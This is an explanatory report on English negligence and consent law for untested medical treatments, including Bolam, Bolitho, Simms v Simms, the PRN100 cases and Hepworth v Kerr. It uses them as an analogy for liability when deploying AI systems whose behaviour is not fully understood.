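# Untested medical treatments as a model for deploying novel AI: when going ahead without full understanding is reasonable

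## Background: negligence, consent and clinical trials in brief

An untested treatment is a drug, operation or device that doctors have not yet used on enough people, or observed closely enough, to know what it does. Every accepted treatment was once untested, so some patient had to receive it first. Can it be reasonable to expose people to something nobody fully understands, and what must the people responsible do beforehand?

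Several bodies decide when a doctor may reasonably use an untested treatment. Courts judge some cases when a patient sues for negligence, usually years after the treatment. They decide others in advance, when a family or a hospital asks them to approve treatment for a patient who cannot decide. Ethics committees and drug regulators control organised trials. These bodies developed separately, and a doctor who satisfies one may still breach the requirements of another.

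### Negligence and the Bolam test

Negligence is carelessness for which a court can make someone pay. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard (breach) and caused harm by doing so. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, defines clinical negligence in much the same way, and adds that the vast majority of patient safety incidents do not lead to a negligence claim.

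The parties rarely dispute that a doctor owes a patient a duty of care, but they often dispute causation. The claimant must show on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that careful treatment would have avoided the harm. A careless doctor therefore owes nothing if the patient would have suffered the same harm anyway. A patient who is severely injured by treatment also has no claim if nobody was careless.

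Breach raises a different problem, because a judge knows roughly how a careful driver behaves but not how a careful anaesthetist does. The English solution comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a jury trial of February 1957. Mr Bolam was a voluntary patient in a mental hospital, where doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which sends an electric current through the brain. His muscles went into violent spasm and both his hip sockets fractured. According to *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, a lecture by a Court of Appeal judge (Brooke, 2015), he complained that the doctors had given him no relaxant drug, that nobody had held him down, and that nobody had warned him of the danger.

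Doctors disagreed about relaxants, restraint and warnings. A firm body of them opposed using relaxants in these circumstances, and some competent practitioners thought that restraining a patient made fractures more likely. Mr Bolam's own expert always told patients that bones might break. The hospital's first witness thought the danger was minimal and mentioned it only if the patient asked, because a warning might lead a mentally ill person to refuse the only treatment that could help.

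Mr Justice McNair told the jury to judge the doctors by the standard of the ordinary skilled practitioner in their field. He said that a doctor who had followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" was not negligent, even if other doctors disagreed. The jury found for the hospital. Lawyers call this direction the Bolam test. Under it, a claimant can lose even with the support of most of the experts, if a responsible minority would have done what the defendant did.

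Critics objected that the test left doctors to set the standard for doctors. Brooke contrasts this with cases against solicitors, in which judges thought themselves qualified to decide what proper practice was and did not let other solicitors decide it for them. An early sign of resistance came in *Hucks v Cole* (1968). A general practitioner had stopped treating a new mother's septic fingers without giving her penicillin, and she nearly died of blood poisoning. Three doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs reasoned that when a whole profession knowingly runs a grave risk that it could cheaply avoid, judges must examine its reasons. Brooke thinks the majority decided the case on a narrower point, the defence's failure to call two nurses who could have described the patient's condition. The judgment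 did not appear in a law report until 1993.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, took up Sachs's point in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Ward staff called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, twice in little more than an hour because Patrick had turned white and was struggling for breath. She did not come, and the junior doctor she asked to go instead apparently never got the message. Half an hour after the second episode, Patrick's heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

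The health authority admitted breach, so the dispute was about causation. Intubating the boy (putting a tube in his airway) would have prevented the cardiac arrest, but Dr Horn testified that she would not have intubated him even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. The family could then win only by showing that not intubating him would have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have intubated him after the second episode, while three said intubation would have been inappropriate.

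The family lost at every level. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", a proviso known as the Bolitho qualification. He said this would very seldom happen, since weighing medical risks against benefits is a matter of clinical judgment. The three defence experts' opinion had a logical basis, because intubation meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which carried its own dangers. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, criticises the qualification for changing so little. The trial judge had himself doubted the logic of the defence experts. If he had preferred the other five experts, he would have been choosing between witnesses, as judges do in every other kind of case.

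Both rules remain in force. The UK Supreme Court restated them in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a Scottish appeal. *Insurance insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that Bolam was restated again by a judge who dismissed a claim against the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust.

### Consent and best interests

A court would treat Mr Bolam's third complaint, that nobody had warned him, differently today. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the Bolam test no longer governs the disclosure of risks. An adult of sound mind decides which of the available treatments to undergo, and the doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance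 to it, or if the doctor ought to know that this particular patient would. The Bolam test still applies to the choice of which alternatives are reasonable, as the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch*, because that is a matter of professional judgment.

Some patients cannot consent because they are unconscious, too ill or too young. Others must then decide for them, based on the patient's best interests. These include medical benefit and emotional and other welfare, including what the patient would have wanted, as far as anyone can tell. When the people around the patient disagree, or the step is serious, a judge may have to decide, as one did about an untested treatment in *Simms v Simms*.

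### How a new drug reaches patients

A new drug normally starts in the laboratory, where researchers study its effect on cells and tissues. They then give it to animals, partly to find out which doses are toxic and which organs it damages, and use the results to work out a starting dose for people. Before anyone takes that dose, two outside bodies must agree to the trial. An ethics committee, which includes people who are not researchers, considers whether the risks are acceptable and whether volunteers will get honest information. The regulator, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain or the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, examines the laboratory and animal data and the trial plan.

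Testing in people then follows four phases. The numbers are typical, and they vary a good deal with the disease.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | What dose people tolerate and how the body handles the drug |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients with the disease | Whether the drug shows signs of working, at which dose, with what short-term side effects |
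| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether it does better than the existing treatment or a placebo, usually with patients allocated at random |
| 4 | Patients in ordinary care, after approval | Rare or delayed harms, and how the drug performs outside a trial |

The regulator steps in again between phases 3 and 4 to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Approval does not mean that the drug's effects are fully known, because trials can miss rare ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance that at least one of them suffers liver failure from it is 1 − (0.9999)^3000, or about 26 per cent. The company and the regulator will probably see no cases, and if they see one, they may well put it down to coincidence.

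New operations and many medical devices reach patients by looser paths, often with much less testing in people beforehand.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Not understanding a treatment's effects can mean several things, and they call for different responses. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers added ignorance as a third category.

When a risk is known, doctors can list the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each one is. Mrs Montgomery, the claimant in the 2015 case, was diabetic and pregnant. According to the evidence, she had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick during birth. The Supreme Court put the risk of injury to the nerves that serve the baby's arm at about 1 in 500, and called the risks of a planned caesarean section extremely small for the mother and virtually non-existent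 for the child. A patient who hears those figures can compare a vaginal birth with a caesarean, but Mrs Montgomery's doctor had not mentioned them to her. The court also said that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because so much depends on how the injury would affect the particular patient's life.

Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. *McCulloch* is an example. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, had fluid around his heart and died the day after he left hospital. His family argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. The experts could all say that the drug might reduce the fluid or leave it unchanged, and that it might upset his stomach, but they could not say how likely it was to help. Patients who took such drugs usually improved, but patients often improved without them,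 and no clinical trial evidence showed that the drugs changed the course of the condition. The trial judge found that neither side's expert opinion was unreasonable or illogical.

Ignorance is worse, because some of the possible outcomes are unknown. On 13 October 1947 two men named Roe and Woolley had surgery at Chesterfield Hospital under a spinal anaesthetic. Staff kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which was a common and sensible precaution against infection at the time. Phenol seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and the injections paralysed both men from the waist down. The Court of Appeal rejected their claims in 1954. Lord Justice Denning refused to judge the 1947 accident by what was known in 1954, because nobody in 1947 had known that this could happen.

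Researchers run trials to improve on these states of knowledge. A large phase 3 trial can replace a guess about a treatment's benefit with a numerical estimate, which nobody had produced for Mr McCulloch's condition. Early trials reveal some unexpected effects while few people are exposed. But no number of trials can prove that every possible outcome has been identified, and doctors cannot warn patients about outcomes nobody has thought of.

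### Novel AI systems

In this report, a novel AI system is one whose behaviour in use its builders and users cannot fully explain or predict. This has little to do with age, so a language model that millions of people already use may count as novel if it can still surprise the company that trained it, and a program written last week may not if it follows fixed rules that anyone can check. The two most important parties are the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it on or among people.

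The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English law in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026), written by a member of the expert group behind the statement, summarises it. The Taskforce similarly took autonomy as the key characteristic of AI, meaning an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result. It saw no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply. A careless user and the developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

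The Bolam test is likely to stay central for clinicians, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary on the same document, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Clinicians who do not understand a tool well enough will find it hard to argue that they used it with reasonable care. But a radiologist who ignores an effective tumour-detecting system might also be negligent, if the refusal cannot withstand logical analysis. Understanding a tool well enough presumably does not require a full account of how the model works, since its own developer could not give one; the firm's advice is about training, validation and the tool's known limits. Causation may be the harder element to prove, because a claimant may be unable to reconstruct what the system would have produced if used carefully.

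Very few AI cases have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes, whereas judges have been applying Bolam to doctors for nearly seventy years. Medicine also has long experience of using treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Before that, doctors relied on its observed effects in patients. People who write about opaque AI systems draw on medicine as a comparison largely because of this history, and some want regulators to approve AI models the way they approve drugs.

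## How a court approved an untested treatment: Simms v Simms and later cases

In December 2002 two families asked the High Court in London to approve a treatment that nobody had yet tried on a person with their children's disease. Jonathan Simms was 18, and a girl known in the case as JA was 16. Both probably had variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of BSE ("mad cow disease"), in which misshapen prion proteins build up in the brain and destroy it. Patients lived for an average of 14 months after their first symptoms, and no drug had prolonged their lives.

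In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), the parents wanted a surgeon to infuse the drug pentosan polysulphate into the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. Doctors in Germany and the United States already used pentosan for other conditions, such as bladder inflammation. But very little of it passes from the blood into the brain, so using it for vCJD required brain surgery. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, then the senior family judge in England, heard the case in the England and Wales High Court.

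### The evidence on benefit and risk

The evidence for pentosan came from experiments by Katsumi Doh-ura, a neuropathologist who testified from Tokyo by video and telephone. His paper on them was still under peer review. He had infected mice with scrapie, a prion disease of sheep, and infused pentosan into their brains for four weeks, varying the dose and the starting day.

| Start of infusion | Daily dose (micrograms per kg) | Approximate survival after infection |
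|---|---|---|
| No infusion | None | 52 days |
| Day 10 | 110 | 80 days |
| Day 10 | 460 | 142 days |
| Day 35 | 460 | 100 days |
| Day 42 | 230 | 72 days |

The last row mattered most, because both patients had already been ill for more than a year. Mice that first received the middle dose ten days before they would have died lived about 40 per cent longer.

Doh-ura had also tested the drug's safety in dogs. At higher doses, seven of them had seizures, and five of the seven died within a week. Three of the dead dogs had a large blood clot where the device entered the brain.

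The neurosurgeon willing to operate, whom the judge called Mr T, therefore planned to start at 3 per cent of the higher animal dose, increase the dose daily until day 11 and watch for bleeding. Inserting a tube into the ventricles ordinarily causes a haemorrhage in 0.5 per cent of patients. Because pentosan can thin the blood, Mr T raised his estimate to 5 per cent at most. A haemorrhage might cause only a headache, but it might also cause further brain damage or death. Nobody disputed these figures, but they covered only complications that surgeons already knew about. No witness could give a figure for the chance that the drug would help.

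The experts drew different conclusions. Mr T accepted that he would be leaping to a new species and a new disease, but thought someone eventually had to. Dr Knight, a neurologist who gave evidence for the families, saw only a "very theoretical chance" of benefit, but would give the drug if a family really understood the uncertainties. Professor Will, who had set up Britain's CJD surveillance unit, gave evidence at the request of the Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own case. His second written report advised against treatment because he expected pain or distress and very little prospect of benefit. In court he was less firm, saying that he could not rule out a benefit and that the decision would be much simpler if pentosan came as a tablet.

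They also disagreed about whether the mice were already ill on day 42. Will had believed that every mouse received the drug before it showed signs of disease. Doh-ura testified that abnormalities appeared from about day 35 and that the mice were dying by day 50. Butler-Sloss accepted Doh-ura's evidence and gave Will's pessimism less weight because she thought it rested on a misunderstanding.

Will may have been closer to the truth than she allowed. *the rise and fall of pentosan polysulfate in prion disease* (2012), a post on a prion research blog, describes the paper that Doh-ura eventually published. In it, Doh-ura dated "definite symptoms" to day 49, but accepted that subtler signs might have been missed earlier. He also warned that the data did not guarantee the treatment would work as well in patients who already had symptoms. The blogger judged the effect of starting treatment on day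 42 too small to be statistically significant.

### The judge's four questions

Butler-Sloss asked whether the patients could decide for themselves, whether the treatment met the Bolam test, whether it was in their best interests, and whether the National Health Service could carry it out. The three English doctors agreed that neither patient could decide, which settled the first question.

The Bolam question was harder, because no doctor had ever infused pentosan into a patient's brain for this disease. The judge admitted that the answer was "in one sense" unclear. But she held that the test "ought not to be allowed to inhibit medical progress", since nobody could have tried penicillin or a heart transplant if doctors had first needed an established practice. She therefore looked for responsible doctors who had examined the evidence and would support going ahead. Mr T had thought the matter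 through at length, Knight supported him cautiously, and Doh-ura was about to treat patients in Japan. She did not think a haemorrhage risk of up to 5 per cent fell outside responsible surgery. Her remark about medical progress came up again years later in the debate on the Medical Innovation Bill.

Harrington (2003), in *Deciding Best Interests*, calls this a "fairly weak version" of the test, because it lets doctors proceed if responsible opinion does not reject a treatment, even without endorsing it. The support was thin. Mr T was proposing to do the operation himself and Doh-ura was describing his own research, so Knight was the only supporter without a direct part in the project. Two expert committees advising the government had meanwhile concluded that there was "no rational basis" for prescribing pentosan for vCJD. Butler-Sloss mentioned their opposition only in an appendix, among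 developments since her judgment, so she had apparently not weighed it. Their opposition need not have changed the result, since the test does not require doctors to agree, but it would have made it more pressing to ask whether two or three supporters amount to a "body" of opinion.

In deciding the patients' best interests, the judge considered their whole welfare. She found that when a disease is progressive and fatal and has no alternative treatment, it is reasonable to consider an experimental treatment with unknown benefits and risks, if there is some chance of benefit and no significant risk of added suffering. She also said that patients who cannot consent should not lose the chance of a pioneering treatment if they would probably have agreed to it. She gave considerable weight to the views of the families, who understood how little the treatment might achieve.

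Of these conditions, the fatal prognosis and the lack of an alternative mattered most, because they left the patients with "very little to lose". A court would be unlikely to accept a 5 per cent risk of brain haemorrhage, for a benefit nobody could estimate, in a patient who might otherwise live for decades.

The requirement of "some chance of benefit" was easy to meet. Butler-Sloss counted a pause in the decline, or a slightly longer life in the same state, as a benefit, and it was enough that no witness ruled out such a benefit. Most drugs with encouraging animal results would pass, so the requirement excludes little beyond clearly futile treatment.

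The condition about suffering was more demanding, and Mr T's plan partly met it. The dose would start low, the operations were routine, and he expected post-operative pain to last one to three days. Both families also said they would not prolong their child's life if the treatment went badly. But the judge could be confident only about the surgery because, as Will pointed out, nobody could predict what dose of the drug might harm a human brain.

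The evidence that the patients would have consented came from their parents. It was probably weaker for JA, who was 13 when she fell ill, than for Jonathan Simms, who was 17. His doctors later recorded that he had asked for all active measures while he was still competent.

The families' views influenced the doctors as well as the judge. Knight was willing to give the drug largely because informed parents wanted it, and Butler-Sloss said that in a finely balanced case she should also give great weight to the effect of a refusal on the parents. Harrington asks what would happen to a patient with an indifferent family or no family, a situation on which the judgment offers little guidance.

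The court's reasoning also depended on its finding that both patients still had lives worth preserving. Jonathan Simms smiled at dance music he liked and scowled at music he disliked, and JA relaxed when her mother was in the room. Without that finding, the court could not have counted a few more months of the same life as a benefit.

### What happened to the patients

The judge, Butler-Sloss, declared the treatment lawful and in the patients' best interests, but she could not force the hospital trust to provide it. The trust's clinical governance committee met on the day of the judgment and refused. Butler-Sloss had already complained that it would be an "unacceptable academic exercise" for a court to approve a treatment that the hospital then refused to give, and said that in future a trust should have the chance to decide first.

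Jonathan Simms's parents found a hospital in Northern Ireland, where the High Court in Belfast also approved the treatment. Infusions began in January 2003, according to Hunter in *Research Briefs*. A draft report by Todd, Morrow and colleagues, *Intracerebroventricular Infusion of Pentosan Polysulphate in Human Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease*, describes what is evidently his treatment. A scan after the first dose showed more blood around the tube, so the doctors stopped the infusions for some days, and an infection then delayed treatment for another two weeks. The dose eventually reached 11 micrograms per kg a day, a tenth of the lowest dose that had worked in mice. After six months of continuous infusion, the doctors had seen no side effects. His neurological condition was "objectively unchanged", although he swallowed better and could again say single words.

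He died in 2011, roughly ten years after his first symptoms. Harrington, writing in 2003, could not say what had become of JA.

Other patients later received the same treatment. *Long term survival in a patient with variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* (Parry, Baker and colleagues, 2007) describes a man of 22 who lived for 51 months after his symptoms began, against a median of 13 months, although his disease kept progressing. Another patient began treatment relatively early and died five months later. In an observational study published in 2008, Ian Bone and colleagues followed seven British patients, who on average lived longer than others with the same types of prion disease. But the tubes often caused complications, and the patients' symptoms and brain scans showed that the disease was still advancing. Doctors in Japan reported much the same for eleven patients in *Continuous intraventricular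 infusion of pentosan polysulfate* (2009).

Bone's study could not show whether pentosan had lengthened anyone's life, because it had no comparable untreated group. According to *The rise and fall of pentosan polysulfate in prion disease*, Bone listed several other explanations for the patients' apparently longer survival. With only seven patients, it could be due to chance. Attentive relatives may have noticed the first symptoms sooner, which would make the illness look longer without delaying death. Patients who received pentosan may also have had more active treatment for infections and other complications.

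The remaining explanation was selection, since patients had to live long enough for someone to arrange pentosan treatment. The 22-year-old man started treatment 19 months after his first symptoms, when he had already survived longer than the median patient. JA had survived for three years before her case came to court. A fair comparison would be with untreated patients who had survived equally long, but the disease was so rare that there were hardly any.

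### PRN100: the same decision in 2018

By the time another untested drug for CJD came to court, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governed decisions for people in England and Wales who could not make their own. The patient, KG, was a middle-aged man with sporadic CJD, which has no known cause and kills faster than vCJD. University College London Hospitals (UCLH) wanted to give him PRN100, an antibody that nobody had ever received. It binds to the normal prion protein, which the disease converts into the misshapen form. The drug's developers had been unable to raise money for a formal trial because CJD is rare and developing a drug is expensive and risky, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Court authorises experimental treatment for CJD patient* (2019).

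Mr Justice Cohen approved the treatment for reasons close to those in *Simms*. The drug might be dangerous, it might hasten KG's death or keep him in a poor state for longer, and nobody could quantify the chance of benefit. But KG would certainly die soon without it, his life was still worth preserving, and the hospital had a thorough monitoring plan. The decision was easier than in *Simms* because KG could still say that he wanted the drug, although he could not retain the details of the risks. Doctors would also give the drug through a vein, and he would need brain surgery only if too little of it reached his brain.

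The Official Solicitor asked Cohen to apply the Bolam test as well as best interests, as Butler-Sloss had done in *Simms*. Cohen refused, because *Simms* predated the Act and he saw no use in adding a second test to the Act's best interests test. The practical difference may be small. Mental Health Law Online's *Novel treatments and best interests* points out that a doctor acting entirely outside professional opinion would struggle to explain how the treatment served the patient.

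UCLH also avoided the confusion of 2002. It had expected such a patient and met the Official Solicitor beforehand, so KG's case went from application to final hearing within days. The law firm Bevan Brittan's *University College London Hospitals v KG* (2018) advises other hospitals to prepare in the same way. UCLH then proposed to treat later patients without a court hearing if the patient and family agreed. It relied on a recent Supreme Court ruling that doctors need not seek court approval to withdraw tube feeding when everyone agrees. Cohen thought this was premature because the first results might change the balance of benefit and risk. *Latest on when to go to court in 'no dispute' treatment cases* (Weatherill and McGough, 2018) concludes that hospitals should still apply to the court before using an untested treatment on someone who cannot consent.

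Six patients received PRN100 between October 2018 and July 2019. Three could consent for themselves, and UCLH went to the Court of Protection for the other three, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *World-first CJD treatment shows promising early results*. All six declined and died. The published evaluation, *Prion protein monoclonal antibody (PRN100) therapy for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (2022), reports no clinically significant adverse reactions and calls for formal trials. The research centre called the results "very encouraging" and said the disease appeared to stabilise in three patients while their dose was in the target range.

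*Results in from PRN100 antibody first-in-human dosing* (2022), a post on the same blog that reviewed pentosan, is more sceptical, though its author has higher hopes for a rival approach. It notes that the patients lived about as long as earlier untreated ones. One man's illness had been progressing unusually slowly before he received the drug. Perhaps three or four patients had the highest dose for a meaningful time, and supplies ran out for two. Results from so few patients could rule out only a cure or severe poisoning.

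The animal evidence had the same weakness as in *Simms*. Mice stayed well for at least 500 days if they received the original mouse version of the antibody before infection reached the brain. It did not help mice whose brains were already infected, as every CJD patient's brain is by the time of diagnosis. A judge who asks only whether animal studies offer some hope can easily miss this. It is more useful to ask whether the drug worked in animals as ill as the patient.

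### Why the court refused in Charlie Gard's case

Between these two approvals, a court refused an untested treatment in the well-known case of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare inherited disease that deprives the muscles and brain of energy. By early 2017 he could not breathe unaided or move his limbs. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, an oral treatment that nobody had tried on a patient with his form of the disease. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had considered giving it to him, but after he had a series of seizures, his doctors concluded that his brain damage was too severe. In April 2017 Mr Justice Francis ruled that the doctors could lawfully withdraw ventilation and give him only palliative care.

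Several conditions from *Simms* were present. The disease was fatal and had no established treatment, the parents were devoted, and a doctor abroad was willing to help. But the experts agreed that the therapy could not reverse structural brain damage, and even the American doctor thought improvement very unlikely. Francis also found that Charlie could probably feel pain, so he did not consider a longer life in that condition a benefit, whereas Butler-Sloss had counted more time as a gain for both her patients. Higher courts left the ruling in place. The parents ended their case in July after new scans, and Charlie died that month.

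Thomas (2018), in *Granting authority to administer novel medical treatments*, warns against concluding that judges had become reluctant to approve treatments that may not work. In his view, each decision depends on the patient's quality of life, and Cohen approved PRN100 a year later because KG still valued every day with his family. The result therefore depends on how a judge assesses the quality of life of a patient who can barely communicate. Butler-Sloss had relied on the description Jonathan Simms's family gave of a young man who enjoyed football on television. When he entered hospital for his operation, his doctors recorded that he could not consistently fix his eyes on a relative or follow a simple command.

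### Research on people who cannot consent

In all three cases the judges were deciding about treatment. Butler-Sloss said that giving pentosan "cannot be a research project", although doctors would learn from it. The PRN100 team likewise could not take blood or spinal fluid solely for research, so it used samples left over from clinical care.

The Mental Capacity Act has separate rules for research on people who cannot consent. They apply to any study that would need consent from someone able to give it. A research ethics committee must approve the study. The study must concern the condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or its treatment. Researchers must also have reason to believe that the study would be less effective if it included only people who can consent.

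The Act then offers two ways to justify the study. If the research could benefit the participant, its burden must not be out of proportion to that benefit. If it aims only at knowledge about the condition, the risk must be negligible and the procedures must not be unduly invasive or significantly restrict the person's freedom or privacy, so brain surgery could never qualify on this ground.

Researchers must also consult someone who cares about the person, usually a relative. If the relative advises that the person would have refused, the person cannot take part. Researchers must normally leave a participant alone if they show signs of objecting, and the participant's interests outweigh those of science and society.

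Drug trials fall under separate regulations, first made in 2004, which require a legal representative to consent for an adult who cannot. There must also be grounds for expecting that the drug's benefits to the participant will outweigh its risks, or that it will carry no risk. Pentosan might well have failed that test in 2002, since none of the doctors expected it to work. Butler-Sloss required only a possibility of benefit, so she could approve the treatment on weaker evidence than researchers would have needed to enrol the same two patients in a trial, which might have shown whether it worked.

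## When a departure from accepted practice is negligent

In *Simms*, the judge could ask doctors about pentosan before any patient received it. A court hearing a negligence claim usually considers a new treatment after it has injured someone. Under the Bolam test, the first doctor to try a treatment seems to be negligent, because there is no accepted practice to follow. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes the incentive that a standard based purely on custom would create. Doctors who innovate would risk liability whenever a patient was harmed, even if the new method was better on average, while doctors who kept to the old method could defeat every claim.

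Hoppe and Miola (2014), in *Innovation in medicine through degeneration in law*, reply that this misreads the test. The defendant must show that responsible colleagues *might* have made the same decision in the circumstances, but need not show that any already do. Richards, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *The Medical Innovation Bill*, agree that the first use of a therapy departs from established practice by definition, but say it passes the test if responsible peers would support it. They are probably right about English law, but both articles rely mainly on *Simms*, where nobody had yet come to harm. Cases brought by injured patients are a better guide to what courts expect of an innovator.

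### A healing leg: Slater v Baker and Stapleton (1767)

Slater had broken both bones of one leg. A surgeon set them, and after nine weeks Slater went home, free of pain and able to walk with crutches. He sent for an apothecary, Stapleton, only to take off the bandage. Stapleton asked him to call in Baker, who had been first surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London for twenty years.

To stretch the leg, Baker sent for a device that one witness called "an heavy steel thing that had teeth". On the third visit he lifted Slater's foot and nodded to Stapleton, who took the leg on his knee, and the newly joined bone cracked. According to the law report, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, surgeons testified that a crooked leg should be straightened by compression and that stretching was improper once the bone had knitted. One of them did not know what the instrument was. The jury awarded £500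 against the two men jointly.

Their lawyers asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that it was dreadful to record such an eminent surgeon as ignorant and unskilful. The judges refused. As far as they could tell, this was the first experiment with the instrument, and if so "it was a rash action, and he who acts rashly acts ignorantly".

The facts supported a much narrower ruling than that sentence, which, read literally, makes every first use of an instrument negligent. The leg was mending, Slater had not agreed to the operation, and Baker himself had said that the patient had fallen into good hands. The judges could find no reason for what Baker did except a wish to try out his device. His reputation did not help him, because the case was about what he had done on this occasion, and nobody doubted his general skill.

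### A broken needle: Hunter v Hanley (1955)

Nearly two centuries later, in *Hunter v Hanley*, a Scottish court stated the rule in a form that leaves room for innovation, although the case involved none. A hypodermic needle had broken while a doctor was using it, and the injured patient objected to what the trial judge had told the jury about accepted practice. Lord President Clyde observed that diagnosis and treatment leave ample scope for genuine differences of opinion, so a doctor is not negligent merely for reaching a different conclusion from colleagues.

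A patient who complains of a departure from normal practice must prove three things: that a usual and normal practice exists, that the doctor departed from it, and that no professional of ordinary skill, acting with ordinary care, would have done what the doctor did. Clyde called the third point crucial. Because of it, the departure alone does not prove negligence. He accepted that the facts of a case could justify even "a substantial deviation from normal practice" (PHG Foundation, *Legislation to encourage medical innovation in healthcare*, 2023). When a disease has no treatment, as with vCJD, there may be no normal practice to depart from, and the argument will be almost entirely about the third point.

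The test is not confined to doctors. A Scottish court restated it in *Comino Properties Ltd against DHKK Ltd* (2025), a dispute between two companies.

### A thousand uneventful operations: Hepworth v Kerr (1995)

Dr Kerr, an anaesthetist, lowered his patients' blood pressure during middle-ear surgery so that bleeding would not obscure the surgeon's view. He reduced the systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings, normally around 120) to 40 and sometimes to 20. He had done this more than 1,000 times without ill effects, and had described the technique in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 1977.

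In 1979 he kept a patient named Hepworth at 40 or lower for one and a half to two hours. The blood supply to Hepworth's spinal cord failed, leaving him paraplegic and incontinent, and he sued successfully.

*Profound hypotension* (Jones, 2002) explains what counted against Kerr. Experts told the court that the operation did not require such low blood pressure. A higher pressure would have been better because it would have shown the surgeon which vessels to seal. Kerr chose the level without discussing it with the surgeon. His article contained no scientific data, and other anaesthetists had not taken up the technique. Hepworth smoked and had high blood pressure, but Kerr made no allowance for either. Kerr's monitoring was also inadequate by the standards of 1979.

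The thousand earlier operations are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each patient runs a risk *p*, the chance that *n* patients in a row escape harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A run of 1,000 uneventful operations is therefore compatible with a risk of paralysis of up to about 3 in 1,000, which is high when the benefit is a clearer view of an ear. The risk could be higher if Kerr would have missed some injuries.

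Jones uses the same low pressures at an eye unit in Liverpool, where surgeons cut out large melanomas from patients who would otherwise lose the eye. He declares this interest, and his article partly defends his own work. The comparison is still useful because the technique is similar but almost all the circumstances differ.

| | Dr Kerr's ear surgery | The Liverpool eye unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the low pressure | A clearer view, in surgery that did not need it | Bleeding would make the operation impossible |
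| Safer alternative | The same operation at a higher pressure | Removing the eye, which the patient can choose |
| Evidence on risk | Over 1,000 uses, but no scientific data | About 500 uses without serious complications, giving an upper limit of 0.6 per cent |
| Choice of patient | No allowance for smoking or high blood pressure | Selection for fitness, with a target relative to the patient's usual pressure |
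| Who decided | The anaesthetist alone | Surgeon and anaesthetist together |
| Monitoring | Below the standard of the time | Heart, brain and arterial pressure, but not the spinal cord |

The unit also tells patients that the anaesthetist will raise the pressure at once if anything looks wrong, even if that means losing the eye.

### The questions for an innovator

No court has laid down a checklist, but much the same three questions come up in these cases. The first is whether the doctor had a reason for the departure that related to this patient. The judges could find none for Baker, and Kerr's was too weak to justify the danger. The second is whether a safer method existed, and in both cases it did. The third is whether anyone had investigated the risks and followed up the results. Kerr had treated many patients but had little usable evidence.

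Courts also ask whether the doctor was competent. In *Seare v Prentice*, a case about an arm injured in 1805, Lord Ellenborough said that a surgeon who rashly practised without ordinary skill would be liable for the damage. But skill is only a minimum requirement, since Baker was eminent and Kerr was very practised.

*Hepworth* also raised the question of how precisely a doctor must foresee the harm. Medical Law Reports' *Hepworth v Kerr* (1995) lists among the questions for the judge whether the specific risk to the spinal artery was reasonably foreseeable. Hepworth won, so Kerr evidently could not avoid liability by saying that he had not expected that particular injury. Kerr knew that he was doing something risky, whereas nobody had known of the danger in the phenol accident of 1947.

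An innovator does not need the support of most colleagues to defend a negligence claim. *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995) concerned exploratory spinal surgery on a patient without clear clinical or X-ray evidence that she needed it. According to Medical Law Reports' *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995), one issue was whether spinal surgery had become a sub-specialty with its own standards. The surgeon won, although only about 11 of the more than 1,000 surgeons in the wider field specialised as he did. PHG Foundation thinks the case offers some comfort to the "super-specialist" whose procedures others think inappropriate.

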